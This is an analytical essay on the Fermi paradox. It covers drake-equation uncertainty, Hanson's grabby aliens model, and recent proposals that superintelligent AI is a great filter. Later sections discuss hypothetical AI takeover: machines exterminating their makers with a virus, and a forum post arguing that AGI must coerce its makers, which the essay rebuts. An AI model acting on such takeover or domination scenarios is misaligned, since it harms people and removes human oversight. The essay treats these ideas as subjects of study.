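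The silence also changes the estimates of the individual factors, especially the most uncertain ones. The median of fₗ falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, while the median of L falls by at most slightly more than a factor of two. Sandberg and colleagues infer that the improbable step probably lies behind us and that silence is only weak evidence about our own survival. They note that this inference would no longer hold if the uncertainty about the past factors shrank to less than seven powers of ten. The inference also leaves out the self-indication assumption, which favours a danger ahead.

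### How much depends on the origin of life

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, Fodor argues that multiplying many uncertain fractions biases the result towards an empty galaxy, that the outcome depends largely on an unusual and poorly justified treatment of fₗ, and that slightly different choices give totally different results. The objection about bias is mistaken because, as a commenter replied, there is nothing wrong with multiplying probabilities. The method doesn't change the average number of civilisations in the nine-factor example, and the large chance of none is a real property of multiplying many uncertain fractions.

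The objection about fₗ is much stronger. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that this factor alone can produce their result. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic estimate in the literature, the chance of being alone in the Galaxy was still 41 per cent. They also found that raising the median rate at which life begins by a factor of 10 billion made little difference. But this changes only the centre of the distribution, and Fodor's objection applies equally to its width.

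Narrowing the distribution for x, while leaving its median and the other six factors alone, gives approximately the following results.

| Standard deviation of x | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 powers of ten (the published choice) | 52% | 38% |
| 10 powers of ten | 41% | 10% |
| 5 powers of ten | 31% | 1% |
| Life begins on every suitable planet | 10% | 0% |

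Even if we know far more about the origin of life than Sandberg and colleagues assume, there is therefore still a substantial chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, but not that we are alone in the observable universe. The recombined literature estimates, which don't use the 50 powers of ten, support the same conclusion. They give a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, with a confidence interval of 27 to 52 per cent. For the observable universe the interval runs from 0.2 to 20 per cent, so the estimate there depends on a few very pessimistic authors.

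The wide spread is defensible, because nobody has shown how life began and its early start on Earth is weak evidence that it begins easily. But the longest waits come from a model of blind search, and real chemistry may have had shortcuts. Someone with good reason to believe in such a shortcut should find the lack of detected civilisations more puzzling than Sandberg and colleagues do.

### Why we seem to be early

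Hanson and colleagues instead asked why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. About 95 per cent of stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting 2,000 times as long. If intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce it. Nearly all civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future, if planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

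Hanson and colleagues combined the hard-steps rule with the history of star formation and the range of stellar lifetimes to calculate how unusual it is for a civilisation to arise as early as ours. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, fewer than 1 per cent of civilisations arise this early in almost every version of the calculation. If no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years and there are six hard steps, we are still among about the first 11 per cent.

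They explain our early arrival by a deadline. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, no new civilisation can arise on an untouched planet after that, however long its star would have lasted. This rules out the latecomers that would otherwise have appeared over trillions of years, so our date is ordinary among the civilisations that do arise. The argument is that our date is more probable if the latecomers never exist, not that anything in the future causes us to be early. The doomsday argument uses the same reasoning about future humans.

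### Three numbers and how to fit them

The model builds on earlier work by S. Jay Olson and has very few rules. Hanson and colleagues call its loud civilisations "grabby".

- In a region that nobody controls, the chance that a loud civilisation has appeared by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ.
- Each one expands in every direction at the same speed, s, until it meets another.
- It clearly changes the appearance of the space it controls.
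- It never dies out, although another loud civilisation may displace it.

The rate of appearance depends on the timescale k, and the power n determines how steeply that rate rises with time. The numbers k, n and s each have their own source of evidence.

**The power, n,** comes from the number of hard steps. The time left on Earth again suggests about four steps, but the 0.4 billion years between the first habitable conditions and the first life suggest about twelve. Hanson and colleagues take six as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. Biologists have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe cancer, which typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell. Any one cell will almost certainly never become cancerous, but a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. Similarly, a galaxy can be far more likely to produce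 a civilisation than any one of its planets is.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the timescale, k, from our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that humanity has some chance of turning loud within ten million years, a very short time on this scale, and that nothing about our place or time is special. They then treat today as a random draw from the dates at which loud civilisations are born. If k were much larger, most loud civilisations would be born long after us and we would be surprisingly early again, while if it were much smaller, another civilisation would probably have taken our region already.

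The date we appeared counts as evidence even if we never expand. They draw an analogy with someone on a strange planet who judges, from how things bounce, that they could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half a metre, and who can therefore infer that gravity is weak without jumping.

If civilisations expanded at a low speed, s, we would see large altered regions in the sky, and we see none. Fast expansion would be harder to see, because the frontier arrives soon after the first light from it. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light becomes visible a billion years before it arrives. At 90 per cent of light speed the warning is 110 million years, and at 99 per cent it is 10 million. A fast civilisation has already taken most of the places from which it could be seen, and nobody like us could have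 arisen there.

The size of this selection effect follows from the geometry. Let v be the speed as a fraction of light speed, and u the share of the universe that nobody has taken. At any past date, the region from which light could have reached us by now is 1/v³ times as large as the region from which a frontier could have. The chance that nobody started in the smaller region is u, so the chance that nobody started in the larger one is u raised to the power 1/v³. For observers in unoccupied space, the chance of a clear sky is therefore

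u^(1/v³ − 1)

If other civilisations occupy 45 per cent of the universe, the unoccupied fraction, u, is 0.55. The chance that we would see none of them is then about one in six million if they expand at a third of light speed, 1.5 per cent at half, 44 per cent at three quarters and 80 per cent at nine tenths. Hanson and colleagues infer that loud civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

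### A universe already half full

With these values, loud civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. We don't see them because their light has not reached us. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. The project's website, *Grabby Aliens*, gives round figures of about a billion years until the meeting and one loud civilisation per million galaxies.

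One loud civilisation per million galaxies is equivalent to about one per thousand galaxies the size of the Milky Way. The first figure makes them seem rarer than they are because it includes very small galaxies, which bring the average down to about 100 million stars, about a thousandth as many as the Milky Way has.

There may be many quiet civilisations for each loud one. Hanson and colleagues assume that loud civilisations begin as quiet ones, and they use the ratio of quiet to loud civilisations to work out how many quiet neighbours we should expect. The figures below are for six hard steps.

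| To expect even one other quiet civilisation | Quiet civilisations needed for each loud one |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere, at a time from which its light is reaching us now | More than 1,000 |
| At any time in our Galaxy's past | More than 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | More than 10 million |

The first and last rows assume that a quiet civilisation lasts a million years. The last requirement is so much higher than the one above it because few civilisations would be alive at the same moment. If their numbers have grown as the sixth power of time, only about one in 2,300 of those born so far was born in the last million years.

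The table links the search for neighbours to our own prospects. If there are 10,000 quiet civilisations for each loud one, any quiet civilisation, including ours, has one chance in 10,000 of turning loud. Hanson titled a blog post on the subject *SETI Optimism is Human Future Pessimism*. The pessimism assumes that most civilisations are unable to expand, rather than choosing not to.

The astronomers David Kipping and Avi Loeb both took the ratio of 10,000 to 1 as a forecast for humanity. Hanson corrects them in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. He and his colleagues did not estimate our chances, and if nobody else has ever lived in the Galaxy, 10,000 is roughly the ratio's maximum, not its minimum, so our chances might be high.

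Moore (2022), in a review that shares the paper's title, is more hopeful that astronomers could find life. If our civilisation is among the early ones, many planets should be partway through the same steps, so telescopes might find simple life even though a search for signals would fail.

### Biological settlers and machines

The model applies equally to living settlers and machines, because it specifies only when a civilisation begins, how fast it expands, that its effects are visible and that it persists. Hanson and colleagues justify the expansion by arguing that, among many groups with different habits, the ones that spread come to hold most of the territory, whatever their reasons for spreading. This selection argument also covers self-replicating probes, which might reach speeds above half that of light more easily than living colonists.

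As with Tipler's probes, it does not matter whether the builders survive. If a civilisation's machines destroy it and then spread, they count as one loud civilisation in the model. Hanson and colleagues' possible loud civilisations also include an experiment that sets off a collapse of empty space, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

A machine takeover would affect the model mainly through its timing. If it is a single event that either leads to expansion or doesn't, it changes the ratio of quiet to loud civilisations but not n. If it is itself a hard step, n rises by one. A delay of a few centuries between the first computers and the first probes would be too short to make a noticeable difference.

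### Small stars and the missing evidence

The case for the deadline depends heavily on small stars. Kipping and Loeb both suggest that planets around these stars may be unfit for advanced life, since they tend to keep one face towards the star and suffer violent flares. That would remove most of the puzzle of why we appeared when we did. Hanson answers that ocean worlds are common and would avoid most of these problems. He and his colleagues also found that solving the puzzle without a deadline requires excluding small stars almost entirely, not just treating them as moderately less suitable.

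That is a good reply to anyone who thinks small stars are merely worse for life than the Sun. But if long-lived planets are uninhabitable, we are only among the first tenth or so of civilisations, which is not very surprising. The date of our appearance then gives us little reason to believe in a deadline, and loud civilisations could be so rare that none will ever reach us.

Hanson accepts part of this in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. He agrees that few hard steps or short-lived planets could also explain why we appeared when we did, and offers the deadline as an alternative for people who accept neither. Cook, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied that the deadline effect exists but is weak. He also maintained that it is a mistake to use both the time left on Earth and our typicality among all civilisations as evidence.

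The two papers also reach different conclusions. Sandberg and colleagues' settlement figures imply that we are probably alone in the observable universe, whereas Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations occupy nearly half of it. The estimates differ because they use different evidence. Sandberg and colleagues rely on our ignorance about how life begins and do not use the date of our arrival. Hanson and colleagues fit the number of civilisations to that date, so they do not include the difficulty of life's origin as a separate factor. Someone who rejects the argument from our earliness therefore has no reason to prefer Hanson and colleagues' estimate.

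Kipping also objects that nobody could test the claim that civilisations expand at nearly the speed of light. Hanson replies that we would confirm a high speed if we saw them, and that engineering will show us much sooner how fast anyone can travel. But engineering could show only that such expansion is possible, not that anyone is doing it, so Kipping is right that direct evidence may not come for a very long time.

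*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) is more hopeful about a test, and recommends searching regions very far from our own instead of nearby stars. It also finds the model in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. A loud civilisation with a million galaxies would occupy a region roughly 800 million light years across, so the universe could be uniform only when averaged over much larger distances.

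### Why we are not the ones expanding

Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that the model undermines its own evidence. The model assumes that we are typical observers, which rules out a future full of people around red dwarfs because we would then probably be among them. But by the same assumption, if loud civilisations fill the universe, most observers should belong to one. We don't, so our early appearance is as strange as it was before.

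A civilisation spanning a million average galaxies would have about 100 trillion stars. If one conscious individual ever lived there for every thousand stars, their total would equal the 100 billion humans born so far. Unless quiet civilisations greatly outnumber loud ones, almost any population in such a civilisation would make us unusual.

Barta considers several ways out, one of which is to compare ourselves only with civilisations that arose on their own planets. Hanson and colleagues in effect do this, because they compare when civilisations begin and ignore how many individuals live in them afterwards. Barta finds the choice arbitrary. If we may leave out loud aliens because we know we are not among them, we may leave out the inhabitants of red dwarf systems for the same reason, and then our date would not be puzzling in the first place.

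Other explanations allow for expanding aliens but few or no observers among them. Automated probes might do the expanding while few individuals live anywhere. The expansion might kill everyone, including its makers. Or the expanders might be machines with no conscious experience, so nobody could find themselves being one. Barta thinks each of these needs an extraordinary explanation. That seems too strong for the machine case, since a probe built to mine asteroids and copy itself has no obvious need for experience. But nobody knows whether a system capable of running a civilisation could lack experience, and this explanation works only if nearly all such systems do.

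The self-indication assumption avoids Barta's objection because it counts only the observers in our position. For the same reason, it also rules out arguing from how early we are. Defenders of the model therefore have to explain why typicality matters when comparing civilisations but not when comparing individuals.

### Expansion that nobody can see

The speed estimate assumes that we would notice a region under alien control. Hanson and colleagues allow that the changes aliens make there might be too subtle for us to have recognised so far. In that case, the lack of visible regions would not imply a high speed, and astronomers might still find faint circular borders in the sky where controlled space meets untouched space.

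*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) goes further and disputes that the model requires expanding civilisations to be highly visible when they arrive, though it accepts that the model limits how densely they can be spread through space. This limit holds only if they would have prevented us from arising, or if we would know that we lived among them. Civilisations that spread unseen and left living planets alone could be much more common, and they would set no deadline.

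Hanson and colleagues exclude that case by definition. Their loud civilisations may let others arise inside their territory, but anyone born there would clearly see that they were inside it, and Hanson and colleagues state that their assumptions rule out the zoo hypothesis. The estimates of how rare civilisations must be therefore apply only if nobody is hiding from us, so they can't be used as evidence that nobody is.

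## 2024 to 2026: superintelligent takeover as the rare or fatal transition

In Hanson's model, machines that destroy their makers and then spread count as one more loud civilisation. Since 2024 several writers have asked whether superintelligence could be a late filter, a step that almost no civilisation gets through. A superintelligence might wipe out its makers and itself, or it might take lasting control and never leave home. But if it survived and expanded, it would be at least as visible as its makers would have been.

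### Superintelligence before settlement

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the Galaxy and develop AI early in their history. Progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power, and AI systems can help to improve themselves, whereas space travel is constrained by energy, materials and a hostile environment. He therefore expects superintelligence within a few decades, but thinks a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries, during which one disaster could reach everybody.

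Garrett describes two such disasters. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons before it is superintelligent, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys the AI and its makers. Alternatively, a superintelligence might decide that living beings use too much energy and space, and release a lethal virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, since a superintelligence would gain little from a body that is slow, fragile and hard to maintain.

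He thinks settling other planets would help because some outposts could survive a disaster and learn from it, and people could test advanced AI in isolation. One reader of Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) replied that superintelligent machines would reach a space colony before the settlers did. The objection is fair if the threat is a hostile superintelligence, but settlement could still protect against a war on the home planet.

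If disaster nearly always comes before settlement, Garrett estimates that a civilisation can communicate for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the three biological and social factors he takes another 0.1, which he describes as highly optimistic. The number of civilisations transmitting now is then

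N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01L

or between one and two. With so few in the whole Galaxy, a radio telescope that looks at one small patch of sky at a time would almost certainly miss them. Garrett suggests that searchers pay more attention to how much of the sky an instrument can see at once.

However, L is an average, so a few long-lived civilisations can raise it greatly. If one civilisation in a million lasts a billion years and the rest last 150, the average rises from 150 years to 1,150, and N from 1.5 to 11.5. Garrett's estimate therefore assumes that such exceptions are extremely rare.

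### A hundred million chances

Garrett's calculation covers only the civilisations that exist now. This report applies his birth rate to the Galaxy's whole history. At one new civilisation every 100 years, the Galaxy would have produced about 10⁸ civilisations in 10 billion years. If each had a chance q of producing a superintelligence that survives and expands through the Galaxy, the expected number of such superintelligences would be 10⁸ × q. That number is below one only if q is below 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million.

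Even at that value, the chance that none has ever expanded is only 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, q would have to be about 5 in 10 billion. Leaving out the first half of the Galaxy's history, when there were fewer suitable planets, would only double these limits.

The limit depends on how often biology produces a civilisation. At Garrett's rate of one suitable planet every ten years, the Galaxy has had about a billion such planets.

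| Share of suitable planets that produce a civilisation | Civilisations so far | Alive now, if each lasts 150 years | Highest q that keeps the expected number of expansions below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (Garrett) | 100 million | 1.5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.015 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.000015 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | practically zero | No limit |

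From the second row down, we would expect radio silence even if civilisations lasted thousands of years, so a short lifetime explains little. The AI filter matters most if civilisations arise often, but it would then have to stop almost all of them.

The filter could still be perfect if the failures have a shared cause. If every superintelligence is unstable for some reason unrelated to who built it, q is zero everywhere, and the silence of 100 million civilisations is no harder to explain than the silence of ten. Garrett would have to show that such a reason exists, but he argues only that the danger is common, which is a much weaker claim.

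### What happens to the machines

Katja Grace objected in 2010 that a takeover does not explain an empty sky if the machines then spread. Centauri Dreams made the same point after Garrett's paper appeared. It argued that his lifespan of 100 to 200 years may apply to the biological civilisation, but we should also see signs of the machines that replace it. One commenter there thought it illogical that AI would help its makers explore space but never explore it for itself. Another asked what would happen if a single superintelligence outlived its makers.

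Garrett acknowledges that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence of a filter, and in his conclusion he writes that the machines die along with their makers. A nuclear war could destroy both. But he also argues that a superintelligence would not need its makers, and he gives no reason why it would die after killing them with a virus.

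A superintelligence that has taken control could do one of four things.

| What it does | What we would notice | What the silence then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads loudly | It would have taken over the Earth long ago | Almost no takeover has ever led to this |
| Spreads quietly | Possibly nothing | Every such machine has left the Earth alone |
| Stays at home | Probably nothing | Every such machine has stayed there for as long as it has existed |
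| Perishes too | Nothing | It nearly always perishes before it launches a probe that can copy itself |

Surveys for waste heat count against loud expansion in other galaxies too, but not against the other three outcomes. In the test above, q includes both loud and quiet expansion. If quiet machines could be here without our knowing, the limit applies only to loud machines and to quiet ones we would have noticed.

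An explanation that relies on takeover can also combine outcomes. If only one superintelligence in 10,000 survives, and only one survivor in 10,000 expands, q is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. Each figure is less extreme than q, but nothing we know about minds or machines justifies figures nearly that low.

### Reasons to stay at home

The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue for the third outcome in the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. Chemistry limits the size and speed of organic brains but not electronic ones. Machines may overtake us in another century or two and keep developing for billions of years, so any intelligence we detect is far more likely to be electronic. Such machines would not need water or air, and might prefer deep space to a planet. Rees and Livio think we do not see them because natural selection,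 which made living things aggressive, will not shape machines. They "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", and may lead quiet, contemplative lives.

Long lives make the problem worse, however. If the machines last for billions of years, most of those that ever existed still do. At Garrett's birth rate there would be up to 100 million of them, or one for every thousand stars, and the nearest would be about 35 light years away. Saying that one machine "need not" expand is a modest claim, but to explain the silence, all 100 million must have chosen contemplation and kept to it. Hart made the same objection to the contemplative Vegans. Rees and Livio also conclude that we will not be able to understand the machines' motives. If so, we cannot rely on those motives to stop every machine from expanding.

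The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed a different motive in a Russian-language article published in May 2026, which Ivliev (2026) summarises in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. In his view, civilisations hand more of their important decisions to AI as they become too complicated for their members to manage. People want to settle the Galaxy largely for prestige and romance, he argues, and a rational AI adviser would reject projects with no better justification. Rudolf Albrecht had suggested in 1988 that the technology needed for space travel might change the motives for it, and that humans could end up as passengers in systems they had built.

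Unlike contemplation, Popov's explanation does not require civilisations to share a culture, because any sufficiently rational system could arrive at the same reasoning if it is correct everywhere. But a rational system chooses whatever serves its goals, and expansion can serve goals other than prestige. As Ivliev points out, an AI whose goal is to preserve knowledge, study living planets or insure against disaster has good reason to send something to other stars.

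According to John Smart's 2012 "transcension hypothesis", advanced civilisations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computing, and lose interest in outer space. The forum post *exponential solitude* gives a related reason to stay, which is that anyone who leaves a fast-developing civilisation falls further behind it every year and becomes an "intellectual dinosaur". A commenter replied with a scenario in which immortal emperors hold back progress at home and a few rebels flee to develop faster elsewhere. The risk of falling behind is a reason for minds not to travel, but it does not apply to simple probes, and a civilisation that does nearly all its thinking at home can still spare the materials to build one.

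The "aestivation hypothesis", which Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković published in 2017, says that advanced civilisations are dormant. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature of the surroundings:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Deep space is now at 2.7 kelvin and is cooling as the universe expands. A civilisation that saves its energy until space is extremely cold could in principle carry out up to about 10³⁰ times as many operations with it. Someone who cares only about the total amount of computation should therefore sleep through the present era.

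Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that a civilisation gains nothing by waiting. Computing produces disorder that has to go somewhere, which limits how much can be done, and the aestivation argument assumes that it can only go into the cold background of space. But today's universe is full of matter that is still far from maximum disorder and can absorb it. Erasing a bit uses up as much of that matter's capacity later as it does now. Waiting also wastes usable energy, which stars radiate away while the civilisation sleeps.

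Even if the physics favoured waiting, a sleeper would have to protect its supplies for an immense time. The more matter it gathered before going to sleep, the more it could compute when it woke, but any rival that stayed awake could use that matter first. A sleeper would therefore have reason to expand early and leave guards behind.

### Selection among machines

The Earth scientist Craig Walton answers Rees and Livio in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* by arguing that self-copying machines would evolve by natural selection. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass differences on, and something that makes some variants more successful than others. Self-copying machines meet all three conditions without living cells. They might try to keep every copy identical, but they could not exchange information quickly across galactic distances, and they would have to adapt to different local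 materials and energy sources. The copies would diverge, and the variants that spread best would come to occupy most of the space. Walton compares the result to a tree of life with the first expanding AI at its root.

Walton grants that an AI could avoid all this by never expanding. Selection cannot force a machine out of its home system, because there are not yet any copies to select among. But he shows that expansion is difficult to stop or control once it begins, so it then makes little difference if most AIs are contemplative.

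Commenters disagreed about whether evolution favours leaving a planet. One argued that evolved creatures do what worked for their ancestors, who moved to places much like home. Because space is nothing like home, the commenter suggested, colonising it might be the Great Filter even for AI. Walton replied that our own machines are already leaving the Solar System, and that he is no longer afraid of a superintelligence if it cannot manage what we do with relative ease. But those machines only coast, and nobody has yet built a spacecraft that can build another, which is far harder.

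Walton also finds it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to exterminate its makers and then have no wish to expand. In Garrett's account, the superintelligence kills its makers because they take up energy and space, but it could find more of both around other stars. An AI could exterminate its makers and still not expand if it killed out of fear and wanted nothing else, or if its goal was small and local. But the explanation requires nearly every takeover to be one of these special cases.

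Walton concludes that either the arrival of superintelligence nearly always kills the machines as well as their makers, or we are the first in the Galaxy to get this far. He prefers the second possibility, which he calls "Rare AI", and cites research on how unusual the Earth may be. If he is right, the silence would not be evidence about how our own AI will turn out, and work on making it safe would not face near-certain failure. His argument about machines only rules out a rival explanation, so the case for rarity is only as strong as the planetary evidence that the Earth is exceptional.

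### One ruler for each civilisation

A forum post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Either humanity is first, or something prevents civilisations like ours from becoming visible on a large scale.
2. Large-scale space industry needs enormous amounts of computing for design, robotics and planning.
3. Anyone with that much computing will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad human-level abilities or better, before they build the industry.
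4. Biological beings would not restrain themselves for long, so the AGI must be what restrains them.
5. To do so, it must be powerful enough to impose its decision on everyone. It could exterminate its makers, persuade them permanently or coerce them, and the post considers coercion the most likely.

The post concludes that the silence is evidence against a future in which AI helps people pursue their own ambitions. It argues that if such futures were stable, some civilisation would have reached one and we would see the results. It therefore recommends that safety researchers try to make the coming domination humane instead of trying to prevent it.

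A commenter objected that we see no large AI civilisations either, so it does not matter whether machines rule over living beings. The author replied that without domination, the makers and their machines must both stay small, whereas a dominant AI can make that decision alone and enforce it. This reply has some merit, because earlier explanations assumed that a whole species would agree to stay at home, and a single ruler removes that problem within each civilisation.

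The problem remains between civilisations, because at Garrett's rate 100 million separate rulers would each have to prefer a small footprint, and the post does not explain why they would agree. It suggests that an AI might consider expansion dangerous, immoral, destabilising or likely to corrupt its values, but another AI might consider it dangerous to stay in one place. The post also dismisses the possibility that we are first because it sees no strong argument for it. Carter's hard steps and the uncertainty about how life begins are both reasons to take that possibility seriously, and if we are first, the silence is not evidence about domination. The inference is too fragile to justify giving up on keeping control of AI.

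### Machines that die with their makers

The fourth outcome needs no motive. If the danger is war fought with AI weapons, such wars must destroy almost every civilisation before it launches its first self-replicating probe. If the risk is the same every year for 150 years, it would have to be about 12 per cent a year for only one civilisation in 100 million to survive, and the average civilisation would last only eight years after entering the dangerous period. A single crisis that nearly every civilisation faces and fails to survive could have the same effect, but it would have to be as lethal as all 150 years combined.

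A commenter on Walton's post suggested how the machines might later die. If all civilisations first build AI by copying their own skills into it, the AI might be clever enough to destroy them but still make errors in unfamiliar situations, and one of those errors might eventually destroy it. The commenter called this pure speculation, but unlike Garrett's virus, it gives a cause that many civilisations might share. However, the fatal error would have to come before the AI had spread, and a machine able to exterminate its makers could presumably launch a probe soon afterwards.

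In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that civilisations die out because they have too few children. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and he puts the world's rate in 2023 at 2.2 and falling. He calculates that if the rate settles at 1.35, the population will peak at about 10 billion in 2084, then fall to 10 million by about 2550 and to 10,000 by about 3000. At a rate of 0.6, the population would fall to 10,000 by 2434. Any intelligent species with medicine, contraception and a comfortable life might decline in the same way.

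Machines would do more and more of the work as the population shrank, so Dougan recognises that he must explain why they do not colonise the Galaxy. He argues that machines never become conscious, so they remain tools and stop when nobody is left to use them. He also infers that machines will not become conscious because, if they did, we would see them spreading through the universe.

Neither direction of the argument works well. A machine does not have to be conscious to continue a task. Bacteria copy themselves without experiencing it, as far as anyone knows, and Tipler's probes would keep going even if their makers were dead. The reversed argument fails because we would also see no conscious machines if no one had ever existed to build them.

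The decline would also have to include everyone, because a community of 100,000 people that grew by 1 per cent a year would number 10 billion in less than 1,200 years. Even on Dougan's forecast, hundreds of millions of people would still be alive centuries after the date by which Garrett expects superintelligence, which would leave them plenty of time to launch a probe.

### The threshold of an industry that runs itself

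Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, puts the rare step slightly later than Garrett does. In a preprint of June 2026 he defines a threshold that he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry". A civilisation crosses it when AI can maintain and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little biological help. This takes six abilities:

- AI that can plan and manage operations over long periods without constant supervision
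- robots that can build, maintain and partly repair equipment
- the use of local ice, metals and rock
- the manufacture of at least some essential parts away from the home planet
- computers and archives that run for centuries
- probes with a reasonable chance of reaching nearby stars.

The machines do not have to copy themselves perfectly. They can make repairs, scavenge and carry spare parts, and a well-established outpost can occasionally send out new probes. Katz's doubt that anyone can turn rocks into rockets is therefore a weaker objection here than it was against Tipler, although the outposts still have to make some complicated things out of rock.

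Ivliev guesses that we are 50 to 200 years from the threshold. No machine can yet sustain itself away from Earth without supplies, and no AI runs a space facility on its own for decades. But he sees early steps, such as the satellite data centre that SpaceX presented in June 2026. Each satellite would provide about 120 kilowatts of computing, and the company planned to seek permission for up to a million of them. He treats these plans as commercial ambitions that may fail.

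Garrett's premise that superintelligence comes before settlement looks reasonable for Earth. AI has continued to improve quickly since he wrote, and nobody lives permanently beyond Earth. But fast progress does not show that superintelligence will arrive on his schedule, or that it would take control and kill us. We also cannot infer that other species would develop the two technologies in the same order, since Earth is only one case and has not yet developed either. Garrett also assumes that the technologies advance separately, but they may not. If companies build space industry to run AI, machines may be established in space well before people are. This would not make our descendants safer, and it would make it easier for a superintelligence that outlived them to spread.

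### A backup for the price of a wind turbine

To show how little expansion could cost after the threshold, Ivliev works out the energy of a 10-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light, or 3 million metres a second:

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

That is about as much energy as the sunlight falling on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. There are roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light years. A civilisation that launched one probe a year would cover them in 10,000 years, at an average power of 1.4 megawatts, less than a large wind turbine can produce. The whole programme would use about as much energy as humanity now uses in six hours. If each successful probe then built two or three others from local materials, the number of outposts could reach between a million and a billion within a few million years.

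The figure covers only the energy of motion. A probe that cannot brake travels the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 14 hours and continues into space, so it can take pictures but cannot leave an archive or build anything. Ten kilograms is also very little for a machine that must start an industry. Freitas's factory weighed 450 tonnes, and Barlow's probes weighed 10 million tonnes with their fuel. Still, a 450-tonne payload at the same speed would need only about 28 hours of humanity's present energy use, not counting losses and braking, so the conclusion that a much richer civilisation could send such probes does not depend on the payload being only 10 kilograms.

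Ivliev then gives a condition for when a backup is worth having:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a disaster that would end a civilisation confined to one place. The backup programme uses a share c of the civilisation's energy budget, and V is the value, in the same units, that the civilisation puts on surviving and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage. Suppose a civilisation uses 10¹⁶ watts and values its survival at no more than its whole energy budget, so that V is 1. Launching one probe a year uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that budget, so the programme is worthwhile if p is greater than about one in 7 billion. A civilisation would refuse it only if it felt almost perfectly safe or did not care whether it survived.

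This is a strong reply to Popov and Smart, because a machine that devotes itself to thought can spend nearly everything on thinking and still pay for backups. But the condition leaves out two things. The backup may not work, and it may be dangerous. Let r be the chance that it saves the civilisation when disaster strikes, and d the chance that the copies themselves cause a disaster, for instance by returning as rivals. The condition becomes

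(p × r − d) × V > c

Even if c is practically zero, the backup is worth having only when p × r is greater than d. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a 1 per cent chance that the backup would work, a cautious machine should not make copies if it thinks they have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning on it. Walton's argument that distant copies will drift apart is a good reason to worry about d.

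Ivliev would limit the danger with bounded copying, regular local checks and a way to shut probes down. A civilisation could also send archives that cannot copy themselves, which would make d very small. His argument does not require every civilisation to accept the bargain, because even if most refuse, one that accepts can still seed a large part of the Galaxy. For all of them to refuse, they would have to judge the risks in the same way over billions of years.

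### Why Ivliev thinks nobody arose within reach

Ivliev therefore argues that expansion after the threshold would probably be quiet. Small probes would hibernate for long periods, use little energy, choose their targets and avoid disturbing living worlds, so we should not expect galaxies full of waste heat. But even quiet expansion should have brought something here, and he considers four reasons why we have found nothing: no old, stable civilisation beyond the threshold arose in the part of the Galaxy from which it could have reached us; such civilisations expand much more sparsely than he expects; they are here but below our limits of detection; or some universal rule holds them back. He thinks the first is probably right because it does not depend on perfect coordination, secrecy or restraint.

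Press accounts gave more attention to the first claim. Universe Today called it the central argument and said that a failure to find waste heat "just means" that successful civilisations are in a quiet state. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* reprinted the article with a summary saying that aliens may have "outsourced cosmic exploration to superintelligent AI". A Russian-language report, Kaduk (2026), in *Почему мы не нашли инопланетян* ("Why we have not found aliens"), said in its headline that a super-intelligent AI "controls" space. Ivliev's own explanation for the silence is that the builders never existed within reach. He allows that hidden machines are possible but rejects them as a general explanation, whereas these accounts suggest that they are his answer. Universe Today does mention near the end that we may be among the first. The confusion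 is understandable, since the paper calls its proposal the "quiet expansion filter" and describes at length what quiet expansion would look like.

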